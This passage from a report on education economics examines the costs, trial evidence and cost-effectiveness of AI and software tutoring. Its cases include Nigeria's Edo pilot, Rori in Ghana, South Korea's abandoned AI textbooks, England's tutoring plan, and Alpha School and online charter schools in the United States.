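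Students attended 72% of the sessions, which came to about 13 hours per student. Those offered a place scored 0.31 SD higher than the control group on a final paper test. But that test covered AI and basic computing as well as English, and the control students had not been taught AI or basic computing. The gain in English alone was 0.24 SD. On the schools' own English exam, which covered much more than the topics taught in the six weeks, it was 0.21 SD. The exam result is encouraging because in Rajasthan, Mindspark raised scores on researchers' tests but not on school exams.

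The main weakness is that many students missed the final test. Only 64% of the students offered a place took it, compared with 50% of the control group. If the extra test-takers in the first group were its top scorers, they would make up the best 22% of that group, and removing them would lower its average by about 0.38 SD, enough to eliminate the gain. De Simone and colleagues report much narrower bounds for the English gain, 0.20 to 0.24 SD, which are hard to reconcile with those attendance figures. The worst case is unlikely, though. When they reweighted the test-takers to account for who was missing, the gain fell to 0.19 SD in English and 0.13 SD on the school exam.

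The result also depends heavily on the largest school, Idia College. Leaving it out cuts the overall gain from 0.31 to 0.16 SD, so the programme seems to have worked much better there than elsewhere. De Simone and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller sample, but a smaller sample makes an estimate less precise and doesn't normally halve it.

Students with higher earlier marks and students from better-off homes gained more. For many of the poorer students, these sessions were among their first times using a computer.

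### What $48 paid for

The pilot cost $31,669, or about $48 for each student offered a place. De Simone and colleagues also projected the cost of running it for a full school year:

| Cost per student | Six-week pilot | Projected year |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson guides and other content | $15.10 | $42.50 |
| Training the teachers | $8.20 | $8.20 |
| "Participant fringe benefits" | $7.40 | $25.20 |
| Computers and other equipment | $5.70 | $16.30 |
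| Internet data and instructional support | $3.70 | $14.60 |
| Teachers' stipends and transport | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| Management, travel and publicity | $5.20 | $5.20 |
| Total | $48 | $124 |

Copilot was free, so the table lists no computing cost. Paying for it would have added little to the total, since twelve sessions would cost about 80 cents at the $0.067 a session that StudentBench recorded for its cheapest model. The total excludes electricity and school buildings, and it counts only the computers' depreciation during the pilot.

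The programme cost $48 per student and raised English scores by 0.24 SD, or about $20 per 0.1 SD. That is good value and close to the $18 that Mindspark cost in maths over its first 18 months in Rajasthan. A larger programme could spread the cost of the lesson guides over more students, bringing the cost per student down towards $27, the part that rises with enrolment. That would be about $11 per 0.1 SD if the gain held. The paper also gives a marginal cost of $9, which may be right for adding one student to a session that is already running but is too low for a government opening sessions in new schools.

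### How $48 becomes a 260-fold return

De Simone and colleagues first convert the English gain into 1.5 years of ordinary Nigerian schooling, and then into 14% higher wages. Nigeria has no data on how much employers pay for extra learning, so they use Kenya's. The next step applies the 14% to the share of national income per person that goes to workers:

*$6,020 × 0.465 × 14% = $392 a year*

A second source puts the workers' share at 0.748 instead of 0.465, which gives $630 a year. The calculation assumes that each student starts work at 20 and earns the extra money every year for 40 years. Discounted at 3% a year, those earnings are worth $7,767 to $12,517 today, or 161 to 260 times $48.

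In the calculation, each 0.1 SD of learning gain is worth roughly $3,300 to $5,300, so any programme in Nigeria that cost $20 per 0.1 SD would get the same ratio, with or without AI. The high ratio therefore depends more on the assumed value of learning than on the chatbot.

The ratio also mixes two kinds of dollars. The $6,020 is in purchasing-power dollars, adjusted upward because goods cost less in Nigeria, while the $48 is in ordinary dollars at the market exchange rate. At 2023 market rates, Nigerian income per person was only a little over a quarter of the purchasing-power figure, so using ordinary dollars for both cuts the ratio to between about 43 and 69. The costs use a later exchange rate, after the naira had lost more than half its 2023 value, so a fully consistent ratio would be lower still.

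The largest assumption is that a gain from 13 hours of teaching lasts until the students are 60. The trial provides no evidence on this, because both the researchers' test and the school exam took place within a day of the last session. In Rajasthan, 60% to 70% of Mindspark's effect persisted from one year to the next. If 65% of the Edo gain persisted each year, about 12% of it would be left when the students turned 20.

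| Calculation, each row adding to the one above | Return per dollar |
|---|---|
| As published | $161 to $260 |
| Earnings at 2023 market exchange rates | $43 to $69 |
| Gain fades by 35% a year until age 20, then lasts | $5 to $8 |
| English gain of 0.19 SD, allowing for missing students | $4 to $7 |

The bottom row may be too pessimistic, because a programme can raise earnings even after its effect on test scores has faded. Even so, that row shows benefits worth several times the programme's cost. But the published range depends on the choice of units and assumes that the gain never shrinks.

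The paper does consider fading in a separate calculation, which adjusts years of schooling for how much students learn in them. On this measure, the pilot bought 0.6 of a good year of schooling per $100 if the gain lasts one year and 1.9 if it lasts three. The paper's projection for a longer programme is less cautious. Each extra day attended was associated with a gain of 0.031 SD, and extending that linear trend over 36 weeks predicts gains of 1.2 to 2.2 SD, depending on attendance. The top of that range exceeds Bloom's two sigmas. Nobody in the trial attended more than twelve sessions, so there is no evidence that the trend would stay linear for another sixty.

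### Compared with no extra lessons

The control students went home while the tutored students had up to 18 more hours of supervised English. The gain is therefore the combined effect of the chatbot, the teachers, the lesson guides and the extra time, and the trial can't show how much each contributed. De Simone and colleagues doubt that the extra time with teachers explains the result, because human tutoring does little in large groups. They suggest that future trials add a group tutored by teachers without technology.

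The trial compared the programme with doing nothing, which is the right comparison for a government choosing between those two options. It provides much less evidence on whether the AI is worth paying for. Equipment and data account for about $9 of the $48 cost. A school that dropped both and ran ordinary after-school English classes with the same staff and guides would get equal value for money from a gain about four-fifths as large.

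Ghana has tested teaching to each child's level without software, by having teachers group pupils by what they know instead of by grade. According to *The Importance of Management Support for Teacher-led Targeted Instruction in Ghana*, from the research non-profit IPA, $100 spent on this and basic training for managers bought 0.56 of a year of learning, compared with 3.2 years in Edo. The comparison favours Edo because IPA counted the cost of government staff's time and found that the gains in Ghana lasted two years. Edo's figure is also higher because students learn little in an ordinary Nigerian school year, about 0.16 standard deviations by the Edo paper's conversion.

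### Rori on shared phones

Rising Academies, a company that supports schools across several African countries, built its maths tutor, Rori, for WhatsApp so that students would not need computers. Rori has more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. If a student answers wrongly, it gives a hint and then a worked solution. A language model interprets what students type, so Rori falls somewhere between adaptive software and an open-ended chatbot like Copilot.

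Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested Rori in 11 of the company's schools in Ghana between February and August 2023. They randomly assigned five schools to use Rori and six to carry on as usual. In the Rori schools, students in grades three to eight used it on a phone for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, with a teacher present to fix technical problems. The sessions fit within the existing timetable, so extra hours at school can't explain the gain, though they might in Edo.

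Students with Rori improved by 5.13 marks on a 35-mark test and students without it by 2.12, a difference of 0.36 SD. Henkel and colleagues report that this is highly significant (p < 0.001), but their test treats the 477 students as if each had been assigned separately, when the trial assigned 11 whole schools. Pupils in the same school share teachers and surroundings, so their results are not independent. The team later estimated that 9% of the variation in scores lies between schools or classes. If the same share applies to improvement, the 477 students provide about as much evidence as 100 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval runs from around zero to around 0.7 SD.

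About 30% of the Rori group missed the final test, compared with 20% of the other group, and those who missed it had started with lower scores. This could affect the result if the missing students would have improved less, even though Henkel and colleagues argue that measuring each student's own improvement rules this out. The test might also favour Rori, since both follow the same international framework of maths skills. However, some older students got full marks at the start and had no room to improve, which would make Rori's measured effect smaller.

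### Phones and labs

Henkel and colleagues say Rori could reach a cost of $5 per student a year, which covers the language model, phones and mobile data. At that level, the cost would be about $1.40 per 0.1 SD, the lowest of any programme so far, but this leaves out the teacher's time, the cost of developing Rori and the staff who monitored the schools.

| | Edo State, six weeks | Rori, one year |
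|---|---|---|
| Computing | Free Copilot accounts | Within the $5 |
| Devices | $5.70, for wear on computers | Budget phones, within the $5 |
| Connectivity | $3.70, with instructional support | Mobile data, within the $5 |
| Adult time | $11.20 in stipends and training | Not counted |

Phones can only fit into a budget of $5 per student per year if many students share them. Suppose a phone costs $50 and lasts two years. That is $25 a year if one student uses it, or about $4 per student a year if six classes take turns with the same set. Somebody also has to store, charge and hand out the shared phones.

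The more important difference is which schools can run the programme. The World Bank team chose schools that already had computer labs, and power cuts and lost connections still disrupted sessions. Most schools in the region have no lab. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025) reports that in Sierra Leone, also in West Africa, 34% of secondary schools had electricity in 2020 and 8% had internet access, while 86% of all schools were within mobile coverage. A text-based tutor on a phone needs only mobile coverage and somewhere to charge the phone.

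Adult supervision appears to cost nothing in Ghana because teachers were already supervising study hall. A government school without a study hall would have to give up a lesson or pay someone to stay late, as Edo did. Neither programme replaced a teacher, so both added to spending. Edo's programme cost $48 per pupil for six weeks, which is more than the roughly $40 per pupil that Ghana has each year for everything in basic education except pay.

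### Larger trials

The first test outside Rising Academies' own schools ran from February to May 2025. AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024) describes 17 schools with about 2,500 students. Eight belonged to the company, four were other low-cost private schools and five were government schools. The researchers wanted to know whether schools would use Rori properly without the frequent monitoring visits made in the first trial. They built cages to store the phones and planned three days of training for maths teachers, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Pre-analysis plan for AEA Registry* (2024).

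The registry showed no results by May 2026, and the pilot was too small to reliably detect a gain as large as the original 0.36 SD. Its designers calculated that the smallest gain it could reliably detect was 0.488 SD.

A full trial is under way or about to start. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes one with 45 Ghanaian schools and 8,100 students, funded in 2025. *Rising Academies*, a company profile on the jobs site Simplify, mentions a trial in 100 schools in September 2026, which may be the same study after a change of plan. No results have been published for either.

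Rori spread before the results were available. Rising Academies said in March 2026 that it had reached more than 200,000 young people, but that figure doesn't measure how much they used it. The company also cites "independent research" showing that regular use doubled learning. One of the study's four authors worked for Rising Academies at the time, and the registry now lists two of them under the company.

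It is unclear who would pay for a national version. The Mulago Foundation's *Rising Academies*, a funder's profile from 2025, puts the company's wider package of lesson guides, teacher coaching and software at $11 per student a year, against a target of $5. Donors still cover most of the recurring cost. The package includes more than Rori, but it shows how much support can add to the price of a cheap tutor.

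The Edo programme seems to have had no larger trial. The World Bank published the data and code in December 2025, so others can check the analysis, but not whether the gain would recur with new students. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes the closest thing to a replication, Google's trial of its own Gemini Guided Learning mode with 1,763 students in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. After eight weeks, maths scores were 0.258 SD higher, and the strongest students gained most, according to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026). The strongest students also gained most in Edo. A government that bought either programme mainly to help students who are far behind could therefore pay more per unit of learning than the averages suggest.

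## South Korea's AI textbooks and England's AI tutoring plan

Andhra Pradesh tried out software in schools before it promised any company a contract. South Korea's education ministry ordered AI textbooks for the whole country without trying them out in schools first. England's government plans to test AI tutors before it offers them to every school.

### What the Korean ministry promised

Under the ministry's plan, Edunet's *AI 디지털교과서 추진방안(안)* (2023), private publishers would build web-based textbooks. Each would diagnose what a student knew, recommend exercises and include an AI tutor, and teachers would get an AI assistant and a dashboard. Maths, English and computing textbooks would start in March 2025 in two primary school grades and the first year of both middle and high school. By 2028 there would be 96 textbooks, including some for Korean, science and social studies.

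The ministry cited Bloom's work on one-to-one teaching and hoped to reduce what families spend on private lessons. About 80% of Korean students took such lessons in 2024, at an average cost of 474,000 won (about $340) per student a month, according to *한국 교육의 고비용ㆍ고부담 양상과 AI의 활용 가능* (2026), a Korea Labor Institute article on the costs of Korean schooling.

Korea already had digital textbooks without AI, but according to the plan, only 13.1% of students in grades three to six, 15.2% in middle school and 8.7% in high school had opened them in 2022. The ministry blamed their similarity to the printed books and expected personalised content to increase use.

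### A price that depended on full adoption

The state had previously reimbursed publishers' development costs. Under the new plan it would pay a yearly subscription for each student:

*yearly fee = development and running costs ÷ years of use ÷ expected students*

Publishers in each subject would share about 400,000 students per grade in Korea. Suppose ten publishers each spend 10 billion won on a book that lasts four years, and each expects 40,000 students a year. Each would have to charge 62,500 won per student to cover its costs. If only a third of those students used the books, the fee would have to rise to about 190,000 won.

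The ministry and regional education offices held five rounds of price negotiations with the publishers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education*. The final prices ranged from 52,500 to 90,500 won per textbook a year ($37 to $64 at late-2025 exchange rates), according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'*. These prices included a 10,000-won cloud fee. In February, the ministry had published a lower range of 29,750 to 57,500 won, and the cloud fee explains only part of the difference.

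A student with all three subjects would therefore cost $110 to $190 a year. The cheapest single textbook cost more than twice as much as a Khanmigo licence in Tennessee, but the most expensive cost less than a fifth of one month's average private tuition.

State auditors later published forecast subscription costs of 336 billion won in 2025, rising to 1.07 trillion won in 2028, according to Asia Business Daily's *Board of Audit and Inspection*. The four-year total is 2.8 trillion won, or about $2 billion. The 2025 figure equals the cost of three books at 70,000 won each for all 1.6 million students in the four launch grades, so it appears to assume full adoption. The auditors found that the ministry had not consulted regional education offices before telling them to pay for the subscriptions from their general grants.

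### Devices and training

The 2023 plan budgeted 25 billion won, mostly for a data platform, and nothing for devices or teacher training. By 2025 the government had spent 1.41 trillion won (about $1 billion) preparing for the textbooks, according to an audit cited in Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal*.

Training was probably the largest item. Korea allocated about $740 million to it for 2024 to 2026, according to the World Bank's *Teachers are leading an AI revolution in Korean classrooms*, and two years of spending at that rate would be about half of the audited total. The government also promised a device for every student. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence in Public Schools* lists $69 million for classroom infrastructure and $43 million for two other purposes. The $43 million would help 6,000 schools set up systems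 to monitor the textbooks and train 1,200 "digital tutors" to manage the devices. That is one digital tutor for every five schools, compared with one field worker for every 10 to 15 schools in Andhra Pradesh.

### Buying before testing

The ministry collected no data on learning before it committed this money. It planned a six-month classroom check of the software's reliability, but this would begin in September 2024, when schools were choosing their books. Studies of the results, lasting one to ten years, would start after the launch.

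The auditors found that the ministry had run no pilot and had not asked students, parents or teachers whether the textbooks should be compulsory. It invited publishers to submit textbooks in August 2023 but issued the key technical standards only in December, so publishers had to redesign work they had already begun. The ministry approved 76 textbooks in November 2024, four months before the launch.

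It then lost the political support it needed to make them compulsory. President Yoon Suk Yeol, who had championed the project, declared martial law in December 2024, and parliament impeached him. In January the ministry let schools choose whether to use the textbooks for a year. By mid-February, 3,857 of 11,921 schools (32.4%) had chosen one or planned to, according to Asia Business Daily's *Low Adoption Rate of AI Digital Textbooks... Daegu Achieves 100%*. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *South Korea slows down AI education* reports that adoption reached 98% in conservative Daegu but only 8% in more liberal Sejong.

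### Few students logged in

Even in the schools that chose the textbooks, an average of 60% of students never logged in between March and May 2025, and only 8.1% used them on ten or more days. If the adopting schools were of average size, about 40,000 students nationwide used the textbooks that often.

At the agreed prices, a school with that level of use all year would pay 650,000 to 1.1 million won ($460 to $790) per regular user for one subject. That is the cost of six to ten weeks of average private tuition. The calculation may overstate the cost per regular user, because it uses figures from the first three months, when teachers were still learning the software.

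The auditors also surveyed 513 English and maths teachers in participating schools. Of these, 85.5% had never used the AI textbooks or had stopped using them. The most common reason was that the textbooks offered little more than a digitised version of the printed book. The ministry had identified the same weakness in the old digital textbooks two years before the AI textbooks launched.

Making the textbooks compulsory would not necessarily have solved this. A member of parliament told an October 2025 hearing that 99% of Daegu's students had registered but only 7% to 14%, depending on the grade, had logged in, according to the online Korean news report *대구 AIDT 채택률 1위 '강제 논란'* (진, 2025).

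### The 2025 reversal

On 4 August 2025 the National Assembly reclassified the software from "textbook" to "educational material", which made it permanently optional and ended the subsidy for subscriptions. By September the share of schools using it had fallen from 37% to 19%, leaving 2,095 schools, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Abandons AI Textbooks After Four-Month Trial*, a summary of reporting by the news site Rest of World. The head of the publisher Chunjae Textbook had predicted a steeper fall, to at most about 3%. Daegu added 5.1 billion won to its budget for the textbooks while other regions cut theirs.

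Publishers say they invested about 800 billion won in total. In June 2026 more than ten of them sued the ministry for 200 billion won in damages, arguing that they had relied on government policy. A separate constitutional complaint about the change in law, filed in November 2025, will probably take at least two years.

Two other cases have failed so far. In July 2026 a Seoul court dismissed a suit by Chunjae and another publisher, YBM, against the decision to make adoption voluntary (이데일리, *'AIDT' 선택 도입 취소소송 1심 각하…발행사들 "항소 검토"*, 2026). The publishers said they were considering an appeal. In August the same court dismissed Chunjae's challenge to the official subscription fees (박, *법원, 천재교과서 'AI 디지털교과서 이용료 고시' 소송 각하*, 2026). The court dismissed both cases on procedural grounds, so neither ruling settles whether the publishers deserve compensation.

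By late November 2026, the government had no new programme to support the industry, and a bill to promote it had stalled. Publishers had cut developers' jobs. Two publishers, Visang Education and i-Scream Media, had cut research spending over the year by 37% and 66% respectively, even though their sales and profits rose, according to the Electronic Times article *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접* (박, 2026).

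### What Korea can't get back

A cost is unrecoverable, or "sunk", if ending the programme doesn't return the money. The reversal left Korea with three different sums:

| | Amount | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending on preparation, 2023–25 | 1.41 trillion won | Spent, though devices, networks and some of the training have other uses |
| Publishers' investment | 0.8 trillion won | Spent, with far fewer customers to recover it from |
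| Forecast subscriptions, 2026–28 | 2.48 trillion won | Mostly avoided |

If the forecast is right, the reversal avoided more spending than the 2.2 trillion won already lost or tied up. But with only a third of schools taking part, subscriptions would have cost closer to 0.8 trillion won, and the ministry had already dropped or delayed some subjects. If the publishers win in court, up to 200 billion won of the loss would shift from the companies to taxpayers, without reducing the total.

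A trial in 60 schools with 300 students each would have cost about 4.9 billion won a year in subscriptions, with three textbooks per student at the highest price. That is about a third of 1% of what the government spent on preparation. The trial would still have needed software, but the state could have paid for a few prototypes instead of encouraging a dozen publishers to build for a guaranteed market.

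### The case for the programme

The strongest defence of the textbooks is that Korea never tested them fairly. They were official textbooks for one semester, during a political crisis. The technical standards came late, and schools didn't have to use the textbooks. Students in Uttar Pradesh also barely used Khan Academy until supervisors made sure the sessions took place. The low use in Korea is evidence of a bad launch, but it doesn't show whether students who used the software learned more.

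In a survey reported in Financial News' *75% of Teachers Who Used AIDT "Helpful for Classes"* (2025), more than 75% of teachers who actively used the textbooks found them useful. But the textbook publishers helped run the survey, and the auditors' figures suggest that active users were a small minority. Supporters also hoped the software would help families who can't afford private lessons. Critics say the reversal wasted large investments and damaged the country's AI ambitions, according to Yoo's *Why halting South Korea's AI textbook project matters* (2025).

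Opponents had objections that better planning would not have removed. A parents' group told Rest of World that more screen time weakens children's reading and communication. Students and teachers also complained about factual errors and extra work. The case against buying the textbooks in 2023 is stronger than the case against AI textbooks in general, because the ministry had no evidence that the textbooks raised scores and had its own figures showing that students ignored the previous version.

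### England's plan for 450,000 pupils

In January 2026 the British government announced trials of AI tutoring tools in England's schools. Its call to companies, *EdTech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*, says private tutoring can cost "hundreds or even thousands of pounds a year" and can speed up learning by up to five months. Online tutors in Britain charge an average of £35.29 an hour, so 36 weekly one-hour sessions would cost about £1,270.

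Giving that to all 450,000 disadvantaged pupils the government hopes to reach would cost about £570 million a year. Licences for them at Khanmigo's Tennessee price would cost about £5 million, but that would be new spending, because the government isn't paying for private tutors now. The five months figure is for tutoring in general, and Eedi's second British trial found no gain from either AI or human tutoring on a broad maths test.

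The 450,000 are pupils on free school meals in years 9 to 11, roughly ages 13 to 16, according to Government Technology's *AI tutoring tools to be trialled in secondary schools*. Like Korea's registration figures, the number counts pupils who could get access. If only 8.1% of them became regular users, as in Korea, that would be about 36,000 pupils.

The government is running a tender for companies to develop the tools with teachers, starting in the summer term of 2026. According to MadeForMums' *Government invites tech firms to build safe AI tutors for disadvantaged pupils*, it planned to choose up to eight organisations, test their tools in secondary schools and make the successful ones available nationally by the end of 2027. Bidders must show how their product will help disadvantaged pupils and suit pupils with different needs. No results have appeared yet, and experts quoted in Chantler-Hicks's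 *DfE’s AI tutoring plan prompt calls for more research* described the evidence as "in its infancy".

### What testing first can save

England's plan limits the money at risk by testing tools before schools buy them, so the government can drop any that fail. This depends on a trial that ineffective tools would fail. Safety and accuracy checks alone would have approved many programs that pupils then didn't use. A useful trial would also measure use and learning among all the pupils offered a tool, with the staffing that schools could afford afterwards.

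Ministers announced the delivery date and the figure of 450,000 pupils before they had any results, which will make the plan harder to stop if the trial results are poor. They can drop the weakest of the several tools in the trials, but a year or so leaves little time to test one over a full school year, analyse the results and negotiate a price.

Waiting also means that pupils who were in years 10 and 11 when the government announced the plan will have taken their GCSEs before the tools reach every school. If the tools work, about two-thirds of the pupils they were first meant for will have missed the benefit.

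## Schools that replace lessons with software

South Korea and England planned to add AI to lessons that teachers would still give. A few American schools instead use software for most academic teaching, the approach for which the class-size formula predicts the largest savings. The best known of them, Alpha School, charges some of the highest day-school fees in the United States.

### Two hours a day at Alpha School

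Alpha School is a chain of private schools that MacKenzie Price co-founded in Austin, Texas, in 2014. Students study the core subjects with software for about two hours each morning and spend the rest of the day in workshops on skills such as public speaking. Adults called "guides" motivate and coach them but do not lecture, plan lessons or mark homework. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), the technology investor Joe Liemandt has put $1 billion into the schools and their software, aiming to reach a billion students. Alpha had about 1,500 students on roughly 50 campuses by autumn 2026.

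What Alpha calls an AI tutor is closer to adaptive software. Price told Krudy and Miller, in *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, that the company uses AI for lesson plans and assessments, "not chatbots". The platform combines Alpha's own programs with outside ones such as IXL and Khan Academy. A parent who described the school in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* found no generative AI there and reported that academic work took more than two hours a day.

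### What the tuition pays for

Tuition runs from $45,000 to $75,000 a year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026), and guides earn at least $100,000. Alpha School itself gives a range of $40,000 to $75,000. The parent reviewer reported more staff per student than in an ordinary school. If each guide had ten students, a figure assumed here for illustration, the arithmetic would be:

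| | Per student |
|---|---|
| Guide's salary, shared by 10 students | $10,000 |
| Software, at the highest fee quoted to a charter school | $5,500 |
| Total | $15,500 |
| Alpha's lowest standard tuition | $40,000 |

Per student, the adults would cost twice as much as a $100,000 teacher with a class of 20, so Alpha saves nothing on staff. The other $24,500 has to cover buildings, workshops, management and any profit. Tuition also includes every student activity, and Alpha School's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives trips to Formula 1 and Poland as examples.

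### Learning twice as fast

Alpha promises that students "learn 2x in 2 hours". Alpha School's *Fall 2025 Academic Talk* (2025) claims growth of 2.6 times the average on MAP, the standardised test also used in Tennessee, and a place in the top 1% nationally.

The multiple is a student's gain divided by the normal gain for students of the same grade and starting score. If the norm from autumn to winter is 4 points and a student gains 10, the multiple is 2.5 and the student has gained 6 points more than expected, or about a third of an SD. If the school had caused that extra gain, it would be a very large effect for half a year, bigger than Saga's tutoring produced in a full year.

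The blogger fivetwelvethirteen, in *Alpha School's Secret Sauce*, averaged the learning-speed multiples Alpha published for winter 2025–26 and got about 2.5 in maths. A few very large gains can pull up an average, and most students still missed the target. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) summarises internal data obtained by the New York Times, in which only 42% of students learned twice as fast in both maths and reading. Among those who began at or below the national median in maths, 37% had met the target by winter.

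Alpha also claims that students master a year of fifth-grade maths in about 28 hours. American fifth-graders normally gain roughly half an SD in maths over a year, so the claim implies a gain of about 0.018 SD per hour, four times the average that Eames and colleagues found for Khan Academy. Supervised students in Uttar Pradesh learned at about that rate, but from a much lower starting point. Some of Alpha's students also put in more time than its slogan suggests, with guides and parents telling Wired that children worked late into the night to meet their goals.

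No independent evaluation exists. Libby Hills, who runs the research firm EdTechnical, told Krudy and Miller that the figures are self-reported, cover part of a school year and adjust only for scores at the start of autumn. That adjustment can't make Alpha's students comparable with others, because the school chooses them for traits that affect how fast they learn. According to *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, by the maths educator Dan Meyer, applicants must attend trial days, be "coachable" and within a typical range of ability, and have no suspension or expulsion on their record. Their parents need to be rich and engaged. The school also pays students for academic success.

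An admissions lottery like the one in Mindspark's Delhi trial would separate Alpha's effect from its students' existing advantages. Without one, Alpha's results could reflect a good programme, selective admissions or both.

### The same model without the selection

Unbound Academy is a charter school, meaning one that is publicly funded but privately run. It teaches online, charges no fees and Unbound Academy's *Admissions* page offers places to any Arizona resident in grades four to eight. Price and her husband Andrew sat on its board, and the school opened in autumn 2025 with the two-hour model. The state tested its students the following spring. These are the shares who reached proficiency, with the forecasts from Unbound's charter application:

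| | English | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level that Unbound assumed | 40% | 34% |
| Forecast for the first year | 65% | 60% |
| Result | 28% | 10% |
| Arizona average | 42% | 34% |

Meyer treats this as a rough test of the model without selection, but Unbound also lacked Alpha's building, in-person guides and money for rewards. Online schools often attract children who are already struggling, and Unbound's pupils may have started well below the level the school assumed, so the scores do not prove that the model made anyone do worse. But they show that Alpha's results were not a useful guide to what Unbound would achieve, although its founders had based their forecast on them.

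Texas Preparatory School, an Austin charter school with its own campus, also adopted the model. An Alpha leader told state officials that the school's pass rate had risen to between 50% and 60%. The Texas Tribune found that the official rate rose from 19% to 21%, while the share of students working at grade level fell from 10% to zero. The state had already been considering closing the school because of low scores and failed audits, and later closed it.

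Alpha's software has kept spreading in public schools, and Arshad reports that more than 2,600 students in Texas and South Carolina use it. Houston's superintendent said that students in the district's two pilot schools spent more time on the apps than planned, which cut into other activities.

### Why most states said no

By March 2026, Alpha had applied to open charter schools in at least ten states, and only Arizona had agreed, by four votes to three (Latin Times, *Arizona Approves Musk-Inspired School that Uses AI to Teach Students*). Texas's board refused by ten votes to three. *How Texas Helped a Private School Chain's AI Tool* (Churchill, 2026) reports that board members doubted the test gains and worried about screen time and teaching by AI.

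Officials elsewhere asked whether two hours could cover the required subjects, and whether results from fee-paying students would carry over to children who were behind, had disabilities or were learning English. In Utah, Alpha's leaders admitted they had not checked the state's curriculum standards before applying. Pennsylvania's education department found "no compelling evidence" that students would meet its standards, and noted that the application lacked even a list of courses, according to Chalkbeat's *Pennsylvania denies AI cyber charter school application* (2025).

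Some of the doubts came from the applicants' own documents. In Unbound Academy's application to Arkansas, *2024 Charter School Application* (2024), the founders said they would start at grade four because they lacked confidence in their English curriculum for younger children. In Utah, three of the five proposed directors had ties to 2 Hour Learning, the company that would sell the school its software. The founders promised to make a majority of the board independent.

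### The longer record of online charter schools

Full-time online charter schools existed long before Alpha's software and also rely on fewer teachers. A 2015 study by Mathematica, a research company, found that they had about 30 students per teacher, compared with 20 in other charter schools and 17 in ordinary public schools. If a teacher costs $100,000, going from 17 students to 30 cuts the cost of teaching by about $2,550 per student.

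In the same year, CREDO, a research centre at Stanford University, published the main study of what students at these schools learn. It compared each online student's progress over the following year with that of up to seven students in ordinary public schools who matched on grade, sex, ethnicity, poverty, special-education and English-learner status, and had nearly the same earlier test score. Online students fell behind by 0.25 SD in maths and 0.10 SD in reading. CREDO translates these gaps into 180 fewer days of learning in maths, a full school year, and 72 fewer in reading.

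CREDO's 2023 national study, which covered the years just before the pandemic, used the same kind of matching. Charter students overall did slightly better than their matches, but online students lost 124 days of learning in maths and 58 in reading. CREDO had changed how it converts scores into days, so comparing the days overstates the improvement since 2015. The losses were still about 0.2 SD in maths and 0.1 SD in reading.

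The main objection is that matching can't capture why a family leaves an ordinary school. Operators told Chalkbeat that many online students had moved because of bullying, illness, mental-health problems or family upheaval (*Two AI-powered charter schools could soon open in Pennsylvania*, 2025). Two children with the same score last spring may progress differently if one has just fallen ill. Such circumstances probably explain part of the gap. For them to explain all of it in maths, the average online student would have had to fall a quarter of an SD behind equally able classmates in a year even without moving, which is a lot to attribute to circumstances alone.

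Pennsylvania's state exam results suggest the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. About 10% of students in the state's online charters were proficient in Algebra 1 in 2023–24, compared with 40% across its districts, according to Katie Meyer (2025), in *'AI-driven' cyber charter school wants to teach Pa. kids core academics*. These figures aren't adjusted for differences in who enrols, and online students are more likely to skip the exams.

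If the schools caused only half of the maths loss found in CREDO's 2015 study, that half would be about 0.125 SD. Recovering it through human tutoring at $2,500 per 0.1 SD would cost about $3,100, more than the $2,550 saved on teachers.

### Why the price stays high

Whatever a school saves on teaching has to go somewhere:

*price = cost of teaching + other spending + surplus*

A lower cost of teaching reduces the price only if something forces the price down. Otherwise the other two terms grow.

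Private schools charge what families will pay. Alpha bases its tuition on that of what its website calls "the nation's best private schools", and does not pass on a saving from having no teachers. Its Brownsville campus, in one of the poorest school districts in the country, charges $10,000 for the same model. Texas now offers vouchers worth about $10,330 a year for private schooling, according to Community Impact (2025), which is enough to cover the whole fee in Brownsville but only about a quarter of a $40,000 fee. A voucher for a child who was already at Alpha is new public spending.

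The software fees are the clearest evidence that price can differ from cost. According to an opinion piece in the Bucks County Beacon that is critical of the company, Unbound's applications show that 2 Hour Learning would have charged about $2,000 per student in Arizona and Arkansas, up to $2,500 in North Carolina and $5,500 in Pennsylvania, where the price already included a $1,000 discount. Unbound gave no reason in the applications why teaching a student with the same program should cost more than twice as much in Pennsylvania as in the other states.

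Pennsylvania, however, paid online schools more than Arizona does. In early 2025 it funded them in almost the same way as charter schools with buildings. They received about $1 billion a year for some 60,000 students, or nearly $17,000 each, which is close to the average running cost per student in American public schools. Arizona pays 95% of its ordinary base rate for full-time online students. A school like Unbound would receive roughly $8,000 per student in total, so the $2,000 licence would take about a quarter of the money.

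Unbound's plan for Pennsylvania shows where the savings would have gone. It proposed 17 staff, including 15 guides, for its first 500 students. At an assumed $100,000 each, the staff would have cost $1.7 million, compared with $2.75 million for the software. The plan also included up to $350,000 for financial services from Trilogy, where Andrew Price is chief financial officer, and up to $350,000 for marketing. It forecast a surplus of almost $1.5 million by the third year and more than $5 million by the fifth.

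Gettysburg Connection's *AI charter proposal invigorates school choice debate* cites estimates that Pennsylvania's established online schools spend about $17 million on marketing while holding large cash reserves. Because the state pays per student, a school that cuts its teaching costs keeps the difference, and taxpayers save only if legislators lower the rate. Some have proposed a flat, lower payment for online schools. Charter groups opposed this, and one online school spent more than $200,000 on lobbying in 2024.

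## Machine-guided university courses and low-cost online degrees

In 2011, American universities ran a randomised test of software taking over a teacher's hours. Alpha and the online charter schools provide no such test. One of the researchers was William Bowen, who had written about the cost disease with Baumol.

### One class a week instead of three

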